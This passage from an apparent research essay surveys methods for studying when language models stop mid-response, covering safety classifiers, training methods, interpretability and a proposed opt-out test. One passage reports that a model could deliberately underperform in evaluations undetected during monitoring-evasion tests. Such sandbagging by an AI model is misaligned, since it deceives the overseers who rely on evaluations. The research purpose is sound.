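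Researchers may also have to search through a great deal of text. Howard and colleagues found two mid-generation refusals among 8,512 refusals. At that rate, collecting 200 examples would take about 850,000 refusals. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the scarcity of examples is one reason researchers might prefer a model they have trained on a harmless rule.

### Responses that another program ended

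Many commercial services stream a response, sending the words as the model produces them, and run classifiers that can halt it. When a classifier halts a response on Anthropic's developer interface, the response carries a stop_reason field with the value "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as standard text. The "refusal" value is misleading for this purpose, because a researcher who collected every response marked with it would have only external cut-offs.

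Developers can also have the service pass a halted request to a second model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that in a streamed response the second model continues from the first one's partial text, and a marker in the data shows where the switch happened. If the second model then declined, the response would read like a mid-generation refusal, although a different model had written the beginning. The second model would have received only the text, so it couldn't have used the first model's hidden states.

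If the developer asks for the response in one piece instead, the service drops the partial text, so the halt appears to come before any output. For about an hour afterwards, the service may send later turns of the conversation directly to the second model, with no marker in the text. A separate record lists every attempt and the model that made it, so researchers should check it for each response they keep. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators using Anthropic's coding tool had to search its logs to find which answers came from a different model.

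Other companies keep less of the evidence. Google's *Safety and content filters* explains that when a filter blocks a response, it also clears the text and leaves a code such as "SAFETY" as the reason. OpenAI's *Streaming events* gives the equivalent code as "content_filter". OpenAI can also hold back the whole response from users who may be violating its policies while it runs further checks, and its *Safety checks* notes that no tokens appear if a check fails. Researchers can't use these blank responses because they don't know what the model had written or whether it would have stopped itself.

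Some newer classifiers are harder to call external. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that checks tokens in batches as the model produces them. Part of the system is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's hidden states. The system can therefore halt a response because of information that no reader of the text has, as self-specific monitoring would. The cut-off is still external, because a separate program reads the states and ends the response without changing the model's next-word probabilities. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of exchanges. But late stops by the model are also rare, so external cut-offs could still make up a large share of a sample that isn't screened for them.

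Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid most of these problems. Researchers who run a model on their own computer know that it has no filter unless they installed one. They can save every token with its probability, repeat a run exactly, and read the hidden states. With closed models, they depend on what the company reports. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the safety classifiers built into Claude Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so researchers with access to it could at least rule out those classifiers as a cause.

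### How much the prompt alone predicts

Once only the model's own refusals remain, researchers can measure how many of them the prompt already explains. They sample each prompt many times with the same settings and record the token at which each refusal begins. They need many samples because a model may refuse a prompt in one response but not in another. Howard and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt at a high temperature. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts refused under greedy decoding received at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal.

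Everything else the model or service receives also has to stay the same, including any hidden instructions and the user's account. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two researchers could therefore send it the same prompt and get different refusal rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher asks the library's model 100 questions about mystery novels, 50 times each. On half of the questions, the model starts to answer and then declines in 90% of responses. On the other half, it does so in 10%. Let pᵢ be the rate of late stops for question i, and p̄ the overall rate, which is 0.5. The variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

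- total: p̄ × (1 − p̄) = 0.25
- between questions: the average of (pᵢ − p̄)² = 0.16
- within questions: the average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) = 0.09

The choice of question accounts for 0.16 / 0.25, or 64%, of the variance. No predictor that uses only the prompt can explain more than that. With only a few responses per question, chance differences between questions would inflate this share, which is another reason to sample each question many times.

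A real predictor will usually explain less than the maximum, because it has to work on prompts it hasn't seen. Researchers could train a classifier to predict late stops from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, as Howard and colleagues did for refusals in general. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) used another method in *Refusal Tokens*, training Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, to begin every response with a special token that marks it as a refusal or an answer. The model computes the probability of the refusal token before it writes any of the answer, so this score depends only on the prompt. However, the extra training may change the late stops being studied.

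The predictor should also estimate where in the response the refusal will occur. If a model always writes one sentence and then declines, whatever the sentence says, the prompt and the position explain the refusal without assuming that the model monitors its output.

An agreeable opening is weak evidence that the prompt left the model undecided about refusing. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled responses to harmful requests from two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The vast majority of responses began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. While the models processed the prompt, their hidden states partly matched those of related models that refuse more reliably, but the match broke down at the first word of the response. So some information favouring refusal was present before the model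 wrote "Okay", and a later refusal could have drawn on it.

Even if researchers can predict from the prompt alone that a model will stop, the model may still be monitoring its output. The question "who is the murderer?" will nearly always bring the model to the point of naming the murderer, so a model that monitored its output well would stop nearly every time. Prompts that only sometimes make the model stop are more useful, because researchers can compare responses that stop with responses to the same prompt that don't.

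Some of the difference between those responses comes from random sampling. At the end of a sentence, the model may give "However" a probability of 0.3, so the sampling program picks it only on some runs. With an open model, researchers can remove this noise by reading the probability of a refusal at every token instead of relying on which word the program picks. Any remaining difference between responses to the same prompt must depend on what the model has written so far. That narrows the cause to surface cues, content reading or self-specific monitoring, but doesn't show which of them it is.

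### What training has already taught the model

Ordinary safety training mostly teaches models to refuse at the start. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to a set of harmful requests. Before safety training, the same model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing the first few words, since even a model without it tends to continue a refusal that has already begun.

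To check whether training had worked this way, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared the predictions of the trained and untrained models at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If P(v) and Q(v) are the probabilities that the trained and untrained models give to token v, the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × log(P(v) / Q(v)),

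summed over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its next words in much the same way as the untrained one.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example responses don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model soon learns to open with a refusal, so it rarely starts a harmful response and is rarely penalized for continuing one. Training on complete refusals doesn't solve the problem. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that the model learns little from the later words of a refusal because they follow predictably from the opening.

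Qi and colleagues made these measurements on older models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, but Howard and colleagues' newer models fit the same pattern, with almost no late refusals. Ordinary training therefore gives researchers no reason to expect a late refusal. Before they attribute one to self-monitoring, they should find out whether the developers deliberately trained the model to refuse late.

One way to teach a model to refuse partway through an answer is with *recovery examples*. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came first, and half the time it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, with the number chosen at random. The text could therefore switch to an apology mid-sentence. When a response already contained 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original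 model went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, and the retrained model did so in 3% to 5%.

This is a large improvement in safety, but it doesn't show what the retrained model is responding to. The random cuts make it unlikely that one phrase sets off the refusal. But every recovery example contained a harmful request, while the ordinary examples in the same training contained harmless ones, so the model could have learned to refuse at any point after a harmful request without using its half-written answer.

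Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to discard a bad start. Their models can produce a special reset token, after which they write a new response, and the serving program deletes everything up to and including the token. The training had two stages:

1. The researchers cut unsafe responses at random points and kept a beginning that a safety classifier judged unsafe. They trained the model to follow it with the reset token and a safe response, without training it to write the unsafe beginning.
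2. They used DPO to make the model prefer an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe response over a complete unsafe response. Other pairs taught it to prefer a safe response over a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe response.

After both stages, the Llama-3-8B version gave unsafe responses to 1.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without resets. It reset on 49.9% of the prompts, up from 0.2% after the first stage alone.

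Resets were far more common than the unsafe answers they could have prevented, so if the comparison model is any guide, most resets probably came when the model was not about to give an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets follow safe text, and in one of their examples the model had written only "Sure," before resetting. The preference pairs help explain this, because they discourage resets that lead to an unsafe response but never those that replace one safe response with another. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts. This pattern is what we would expect if the prompt triggered many of the resets, but the experiment didn't test that directly.

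Later methods make the correction more specific. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) trains a model to go back to any point in its response and replace only the offending passage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and then produces a token that specifies how far to go back. Researchers can check more than they could with a bare reset, including whether the model identified the right violation and passage. Success on new material would be good evidence that the model reads the content, but another model given the same text could also succeed.

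Developers can also make training affect later parts of a response without teaching the model an explicit correction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that trains in stages. The paper measures how strongly training suppresses the words of unsafe responses, and the average between tokens 20 and 100 is 9.0 with this method, compared with 3.3 with standard DPO. A model trained this way may stop late even though it never saw an example of a late refusal.

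Researchers need to know how a model was trained before they interpret its late refusals. Zhang and colleagues started from models without safety training because developers had trained the finished chat versions on private data. A study of late refusals could also start from such models and teach them a harmless rule, such as the ban on revealing endings, using only examples that refuse in the first sentence. If a model later stopped halfway through a summary, the researchers would at least know that no example had taught it to stop there.

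### A late refusal traced inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a response in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gave some information on how to make a weapon, then declined to provide details. The researchers approximated the model with a more interpretable one made of *features*, units that tend to become active for a recognisable concept such as a place or a type of request. They traced which features contributed to each word, then tested the results by changing features in the original model.

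The model named the weapon in the first word of its response but didn't refuse there. On that word, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at only about 30% and 10% of the levels they reached when a user asked for the same thing directly. The model then restated the request in its own words, in a phrase that began "To make a". On that phrase, features for making this kind of weapon reached about 80% of their level for the direct request and activated the features for harmful requests.

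The model apparently had the subject and the request for instructions but hadn't combined them until it wrote them down together. To test this, the researchers activated one of the "making" features earlier, on the first word, at ten times its later strength. This activated the features for harmful requests, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general didn't have the same effect. Refusal was less likely than continuing at every strength the researchers tried.

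Even after the restatement, the model had only about a 5% chance of switching directly to a refusal. Once it had given the first specific detail, it was very likely to continue to the end of the clause or sentence. The refusal then began with "However". Features that respond to the start of a new sentence and features for harmful requests together made this word more likely.

The role of the sentence boundary is only partly clear. When Lindsey and colleagues switched off the new-sentence features but held the model's attention fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention change too, the model continued the answer. The main mechanism therefore seems to depend on attention, which their method doesn't trace. They suggest that the model may have been ready to refuse earlier and that the new sentence provided the opportunity.

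This case shows that a refusal can depend on what the model has just written, so the prompt alone doesn't explain all late stops. But it provides no evidence of self-specific monitoring. The same features responded to the request in the model's own words and in a user's words, which fits content reading. The researchers didn't test other wordings of the restatement, so the model may also have been reacting to the phrase itself. The case is a single response, chosen from the prompts on which their method worked, and they found the method informative on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Small changes to the prompt made the model much more likely to refuse immediately after restating the request.

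The delay matters for anyone collecting refusals, because a refusal may begin well after the text that caused it. Researchers should record both the starting token and the sentence and clause boundaries that the model passed. A model that stops at the first boundary after a problem may have detected it just as quickly as one that stops mid-sentence.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Howard and colleagues used three classifier models to label responses and accepted the label that at least two assigned. This is a sensible way to count refusals, but labels for whole responses don't show where a refusal begins, which matters in a study of late stops. In the Claude case, a search for "I cannot" would miss the start, because the response had already shifted toward refusal at "However".

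To see how the labels differ, suppose a visitor asks the library's model for the whole plot of *The Winter Ferry*, but the model's rule forbids only the ending. The categories below are a proposal.

| What the model writes | Label |
|---|---|
| Part of the plot, then breaks off and declines to continue | Mid-generation refusal |
| "You're asking about *The Winter Ferry*", then declines | Delayed refusal, since it has given none of the answer |
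| The plot up to the last chapter, then declines to give the ending | Partial refusal |
| The whole plot, with a warning about spoilers | Added caveat |
| Part of the plot, then only vague remarks, with no explanation | Possible unannounced withdrawal |

Partial refusals are the hardest to separate from mid-generation refusals. If a model opens with "I'll describe everything except the ending," its later refusal only carries out that plan. Without such an opening, the model may have planned the refusal or may have stopped because of what it had just written. The Claude response could be labeled either way because it gave general information and withheld the details. Researchers can group these cases separately and check whether including them changes the results.

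A response that gives the answer with a caveat doesn't belong in the sample, because the model didn't refuse. But the model may have detected the same problem that leads to refusals in other responses, so researchers should record caveats and not count those responses as cases where it detected nothing.

Labellers should mark the start of the refusal before they know the results of any later test. A second group could then read only the text before that point and judge whether it already contains part of the requested answer. If they also saw the refusal, they might see problems in earlier sentences that were harmless.

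A model that withdraws from a task without saying so may leave nothing in the text to mark. In tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A single poor answer is weak evidence of withdrawal, because a model that can't do the task may give the same answer. Comparing many matched tasks is more informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the library's model covers every requested chapter in 90% of its summaries of romances but in only 60% of its summaries of mystery novels of similar length, and never mentions the omissions. The gap would suggest withdrawal, provided that the mystery novels aren't harder to summarise. Researchers who want to study this kind of withdrawal therefore need to measure completion rates rather than collect refusals.

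## Building an opt-out test for a model that is partway through a response

A collection of late refusals shows when a model stops, but not what it would have written if it had continued. Animal researchers handled a similar problem by adding forced trials, in which the animal could not opt out, and the same approach could work for a model partway through an answer. The design described here is a proposal. Researchers have tried several of its parts on factual questions and whole requests, but apparently never on half-finished answers.

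### Refusals track harm rather than error

An animal declines a trial when it is likely to get it wrong. A model that refuses to give away the end of *The Winter Ferry* may be able to name the murderer correctly, and the more accurate its answer would be, the more reason there is to stop. If researchers scored the library's model on factual accuracy and it was careful about spoilers, it would score lower on the trials it finished when it could opt out than on forced trials, because it would have declined the questions it could answer best.

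Scoring answers on whether they follow the rule, instead of whether their facts are right, fixes most of this problem. A finished answer is correct if it keeps the ending secret and an error if it gives the ending away. A model that opts out before a spoiler is then in much the same position as a monkey that declines a test after forgetting the picture. But a model may be good at telling that it doesn't know a date and poor at telling that its next sentence will break a rule, so results on factual questions are only indirect evidence about refusals.

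An ordinary refusal rate can't replace this test, because it doesn't show what the refusals prevented. In *RefusalBench*, Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic gave 19 models the same biology research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A high rate could mean that a model is good at recognising risky requests, or that it refuses nearly everything in biology.

Refusal rates can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 was asked to choose between a sure option and a gamble. On one task, 89% of calls ended in a refusal when the gamble was listed first, compared with 1% when the sure option was listed first. A safety filter returned a refusal code without a reason, so these refusals may have been external cut-offs.

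### Running a trial

Suppose researchers invent 200 mystery novels, so that no model can have read about them. They put each plot in the model's instructions, along with the rule against revealing the culprit, and write questions that the model could answer with or without a spoiler. Each trial has four steps:

1. The model begins its answer as usual, and the program stops it at the end of the second sentence.
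2. The program inserts a short marker, which the instructions have already explained.
3. On a free trial, the model writes one of two arbitrary symbols. One means that it will finish the answer, and the other that it gives up the trial. On a forced trial, the program writes the "finish" symbol itself.
4. If the trial continues, the model finishes the answer. A checker who doesn't know whether the trial was free or forced compares the answer with the plot and records whether it reveals the culprit.

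The researchers should decide in advance how far into the response to pause. If they paused whenever an answer began to look risky, the pause would be a cue to opt out. Pausing between sentences gives the model a natural place to stop. This matters because the late refusal traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku began only with a new sentence. A second pause, after four sentences, would show whether the model's opt-out decisions improve as more of the answer appears.

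Some answers will already have revealed the culprit before the pause. Researchers should analyse these separately, because the model can detect the violation by reading the text. In the remaining answers, any violation is still to come. In a simpler version of the test, the model either judges whether the text so far has broken the rule or opts out. This resembles the animal experiments more closely, but it tests confidence in a judgement that any reader could make.

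An arbitrary symbol is better than a refusal in words because developers have trained models extensively on phrases such as "I'm sorry". The symbols should swap meanings on half of the trials, in case the model prefers one of them or favours whichever option the instructions list first. The program should choose at random which trials are forced. The task also has to be hard enough that forced answers break the rule fairly often, since a model that never fails has no reason to opt out.

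The pay-offs determine when opting out makes sense. Suppose that keeping the rule earns 1 point, breaking it costs L points, and opting out earns nothing. If the model has probability s of finishing without a spoiler, then finishing is worth

s − L × (1 − s)

on average, which is above zero only when s > L / (1 + L). With L = 1, the model should finish whenever it is more likely than not to keep the rule. With L = 3 it should finish only if s is above 75%, and with L = 9 only if s is above 90%.

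Researchers can state these point values in a sentence and then give no feedback, so the model, unlike an animal in training, can't learn during the experiment which answers go unrewarded. However, the model may ignore the points because it receives no actual reward. Researchers can check this by varying L, because a model that takes the points into account should opt out more as the penalty rises.

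### Finishing a trial that the model declined

An experimenter never finds out whether a monkey would have passed a test it declined, and has to estimate this from forced trials of the same kind. With a model, researchers can save the text at the pause and have the model finish the same answer as many times as they like. Suppose the library's model opts out after writing that the captain's alibi depends on a stopped watch. The researchers make 20 copies of the unfinished answer and force the model to complete each one. If 14 of them name the ship's doctor as the murderer, the declined answer had about a 70% risk of naming him.

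Copying also rules out a comparison that animal researchers rely on, between trials the animal chose to take and similar-looking trials it was forced to take. A monkey's memory can differ between two such trials, but every copy of an unfinished answer gives the model the same hidden states. If the model opts out on 40 of 100 copies, which 40 depends only on random sampling, so the copies it chose to finish will break the rule about as often as the copies it was forced to finish.

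The comparison of chosen and forced trials has to use many different unfinished answers. If the model keeps the rule more often on chosen trials, its opt-outs depend on something related to the risk of breaking it. But a reader could see the same unfinished answers, so to show privileged access, researchers would also have to find out how well an outsider could predict the risk from them.

### Sensitivity and readiness to stop

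A model can opt out often because it detects many spoilers or because it opts out readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that the theory assumes an observer who responds whenever the evidence for a signal passes a threshold. In the library test, the response is opting out, and a signal is present if the answer breaks the rule when the model has to finish it. A *hit* is an opt-out on an answer that would have broken the rule, and a *false alarm* is an opt-out on one that would have kept it.

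Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. Sensitivity and criterion are then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A d' of zero means the model opts out equally often whether or not the rule is at risk. A positive c means the model is biased against opting out, and a negative c means it is biased toward opting out. The table gives invented results for three models, each tested on 100 answers that break the rule when forced and 100 that keep it.

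| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| False alarms | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Overall opt-out rate | 50% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Rule kept on forced trials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rule kept on chosen trials | 80% | 66% | 50% |
| d' | 1.68 | 1.64 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.82 | 0 |

Models A and B are almost equally sensitive, although A stops nearly twice as often. Model C stops exactly as often as A but detects nothing. The improvement from forced to chosen trials is 30 percentage points for A and only 16 for B, so it is also misleading on its own. Researchers should report d' and c alongside it.

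d' can mislead when false alarms are rare. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can appear to have a high d' merely because it rarely gives one of the responses. The formula also fails when a rate is exactly zero, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. With this correction, a model that opts out on 10 of 100 risky answers and none of 100 safe ones has a d' of 1.32. With ten times as many trials and the same percentages, its d' would be 2.01, so the estimate partly depends on the number of trials.

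The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for risky and safe answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes an alternative for cases where it isn't. Researchers plot z(H) against z(F) at many thresholds, which should give a straight line under the theory. If its slope is k, they calculate

dₐ = √(2 / (1 + k²)) × (the line's intercept)

which equals d' when k = 1. With an open model this takes no extra trials, because researchers can read the probability of the opt-out symbol at each pause and apply any threshold they like afterwards.

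Even perfect monitoring at the pause would not give perfect scores, because sampling after the pause can still lead to either outcome. Researchers can allow for this by plotting the opt-out rate against the risk they measured from the forced copies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses a similar method, in which the curve's steepness corresponds to d' and the point where it crosses 50% to c.

### Passing a question to a teammate

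*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapted the animal experiments to factual and scientific questions. It tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, using two games that don't rely on the models' self-reports.

In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and the aim is for the two to get as many questions right as possible. A baseline test that each model had already taken without a teammate served as the forced trials. The questions came from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and each set also appeared in the other's answer format. The game began with a record of earlier questions that marked the teammate's answers right or wrong, so the model could estimate the teammate's accuracy.

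A model might simply pass on questions that look hard, so Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after controlling for other variables. The controls included each question's subject, human-rated difficulty, answer type, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right.

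After these controls, the correlation between answering a question correctly at baseline and choosing to answer it in the game was never above 0.3, and few models showed a reliable relationship on all four question sets. Correctness is a rough guide to confidence, since a model can be sure and wrong, so Ackerman also used entropy. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one option and high when it spreads its probability across several. On that measure, the best model's correlation came close to 0.5. Newer models generally did better, so current ones may well exceed these figures.

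Surface features often predicted the decision at least as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and they could be misleading. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on those questions at baseline. OpenAI's models also leaned towards answering in nearly every case. A strong lean like that restricts how much a model can gain from knowing its own limits. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to beat the better of its two members, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

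Ackerman also tried a Pass Game without a teammate, in which the model gained a point for a right answer, lost a point for a wrong one, and could pass. How hard a question would seem to people affected decisions more in this game than in the Delegate Game. The same may happen in the library test, which has almost the same pay-offs. In another variant, the model first wrote only its decision and saw the question again if it chose to answer. This reduces competition between the answer and the decision to delegate, much as the early choice did for Hampton's monkeys. The effect became smaller but generally remained.

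The Second Chance Game is more relevant to stopping mid-answer, because the model has to anticipate its own output. It sees a question from the baseline test, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and has to choose a different one without seeing the earlier answer. For comparison, Ackerman also told models that their answer had been lost in transmission and asked them to choose again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model changes 20% of its answers when told they were lost and 50% when told they were wrong. Perfect knowledge of its own answers would have raised the rate by 80 points, to 100%. The rate rose by 30 points, so the model scores 30/80, or 0.375.

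Many models scored above zero, but they could have done so by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or answering more erratically. Random choice would have produced chance accuracy on the questions a model had originally got wrong, and the models with raised change rates all did better than chance. A model that avoids its first choice should usually move to its second, and most did. Many models failed the check for erratic answers because their answers became less certain than at baseline. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both sets of multiple-choice questions, and even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

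These results are the better evidence that some models can anticipate what they would say. But a model's first answer is often the most obvious one, so a model could pass the same checks by avoiding whatever most models would say. Ruling this out would require a comparison with other models' answers.

### Answering with and without the option to abstain

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to the forced and free trials of animal research. They gave four models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions twice, first with four answers and then with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the others right.

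The researchers measured GPT-4o's confidence as the probability it gave its answer in the round where it had to answer, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. This confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia. At about 77% confidence, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

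The totals also allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. Assuming GPT-4o would have given the same answers in both rounds, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right, for a d' of only about 0.26. Its abstentions followed its confidence more than anything else the researchers measured, but they separated wrong answers from right ones poorly. The prompt may have contributed to this by falsely warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

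In another phase, the researchers told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Models abstained more as the threshold rose, so an instruction alone can shift a model's criterion for abstaining. GPT-4o was still very cautious, and when its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, hardly responded to the original instruction, but with 13 of 20 paraphrases it abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. A model that never opts out may therefore have misunderstood the offer.

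Kumaran and colleagues also used steering, adding a vector to Gemma's hidden states to raise or lower its confidence. Abstentions fell from 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. This shows that the model's internal states at that point affect whether it abstains. It is weaker evidence that confidence is the cause, because the researchers built the vector by comparing trials where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with trials where that preference was weak. The vector may therefore partly represent a readiness to abstain. In their statistical analysis, a shift in confidence accounts for about two thirds of the effect, but the measure of confidence includes the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same as the behaviour the analysis is meant to explain.

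In a separate run, the models saw their own earlier answers and rated how likely each was to be right. These ratings predicted abstention even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. The researchers suggest that a second-order evaluation may contribute to the decision to abstain, but acknowledge that the results don't establish this. The ratings were less accurate than the probabilities, and another model could also have rated the same answers.

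### Predicting one's own refusals

Those studies test whether models know when they are likely to be wrong. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) studied refusals directly. Four models each saw 300 requests, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, on ten sensitive topics, along with paraphrases. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request, then received the same request in a fresh conversation without the prediction. A hit was a correctly predicted refusal, and a false alarm was a predicted refusal of a request the model then answered.

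| Model | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% |

Llama had the second-highest sensitivity but the lowest accuracy, because it predicted refusal far too often. Accuracy alone would not have shown that it could tell the two kinds of request apart.

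Sensitivity was much lower for requests that a model refused only some of the time, with d' between 0.5 and 2.1. GPT-5.2's sensitivity fell from 1.78 on requests it nearly always answered to 0.51 on requests it usually answered but sometimes refused. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because nobody can reliably predict a refusal that depends on chance. But these cases matter most, because a model needs little knowledge of itself to predict whether it will refuse a request that is obviously harmful or obviously safe.

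Gondil reports no comparison with another model's predictions of the same refusals, so the high d' values can't show privileged access. A model could judge how harmful a request looks and predict a refusal whenever it looks bad enough, and another model might do just as well. The errors fit this explanation. They were most common on requests labelled "likely harmful", and most were false alarms, as if the models had recognised the harm but overestimated how strictly they would respond to it. Gondil gives a similar explanation, that the models' actual threshold for refusing was higher than they predicted.

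The models also made their predictions before writing anything, so the predictions concern refusing a prompt more than stopping partway through a response. Researchers could adapt the method by asking for the prediction at the pause and comparing it with what the model does when it continues normally. They would need to decide beforehand how to count partial refusals. When Gondil stopped counting these as refusals, the accuracy of the Claude and GPT models changed by 15 to 32 percentage points.

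### Leaving a conversation

Some researchers have given models a way to leave a conversation, which looks like a ready-made opt-out. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compared three methods: a tool the model could call, a set phrase it could write, and a question inserted after each response about whether it wanted to continue. When tested on real conversations between people and chatbots, models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and method.

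The true rates are probably lower. Models were often more likely to leave when a different model had written the earlier responses, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. Models also sometimes misread the inserted question. For example, a model that had been translating text might treat the question as more text to translate. About 22% of the departures the researchers examined for one model were mistakes of this kind. After correcting for both problems, they estimate rates from 0.06% to 7%.

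Leaving and refusing overlap, but they are different behaviours. In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without refusing. Prompts written to get around safety training made two Qwen models refuse less but often leave more. For the tool and the set phrase, the researchers couldn't observe both behaviours in one response, so they estimated how often a model would leave without refusing by multiplying two separately measured rates for each prompt. This assumes the two behaviours are independent on any given prompt.

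*What drives LLM bail*, a small follow-up study of Gemma-3-12B, found more direct evidence that leaving differs from refusing. Steering one internal feature strongly changed how often the model left but barely affected how often it refused, and steering a refusal direction did the reverse. Compared with a question that made an explanation optional, one that required the model to explain its choice more than doubled the rate of leaving, and one that forbade an explanation halved it. An opt-out test should therefore ask only for a single symbol.

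The three methods also led models to leave in response to different prompts. Ensign and colleagues had expected a desire to leave to be fairly stable, according to their blog post, also titled *The LLM Has Left The Chat*. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used the same team's 1,630 test prompts on newer open models and found that they hardly ever left, and Gemma-4-12B never did. A test on such a model would have no opt-outs to analyse.

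Commercial models may also end conversations because their developers have told them when to do so. In August 2025, Anthropic began letting Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 close a consumer chat when the user asks, or as a last resort after repeated attempts to redirect them. Mehta (2026), in *AI Can Hang Up Now, It Still Takes the Abuse*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a similar tool and similar instructions. The model ended all 12 conversations in which the user asked it to, 8 of 16 in which the user kept making harmful requests, and none of 16 with verbal abuse. Apart from the abuse result, the model largely followed its instructions. In two of the conversations with harmful requests, it supplied the forbidden information and did not end the conversation.

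None of these studies measured what the departures prevented. They had no forced trials with an independent score, and the model decided whether to leave between responses rather than during one. Their main lesson for the library test is that a model's use of an exit may differ from its refusals. Researchers should therefore also have the model continue the same unfinished answers without an opt-out offer, and check whether it opts out on the answers it would otherwise refuse to finish. If it doesn't, the test may be measuring something other than the mechanism behind mid-generation refusals.

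## Checking for learned cues: controls within the text and transfer to new cases

If the library's model mostly opts out of answers that would have named the culprit, something in those answers is guiding it. The cue may be a phrase like "the watch proves", just as a monkey may rely on the length of a delay. Researchers can measure how much of the model's success the visible words explain, and change the words to see whether the model still stops in the right places. They have used several of these controls on models' reports about themselves, but apparently not on refusals partway through an answer, so the refusal versions are proposals.

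### What the words alone can predict

The easiest control to run is a classifier that uses only word counts. Suppose researchers have 2,000 unfinished answers from the opt-out test and have made the model finish each one several times, so they know which were likely to break the rule. They count how often each word appears in each question and unfinished answer, train a classifier to pick out the risky answers from these counts, and compare its sensitivity (d') with that of the model's opt-outs. They should test the classifier on novels left out of its training data, because otherwise it may learn that answers mentioning a certain doctor are risky.

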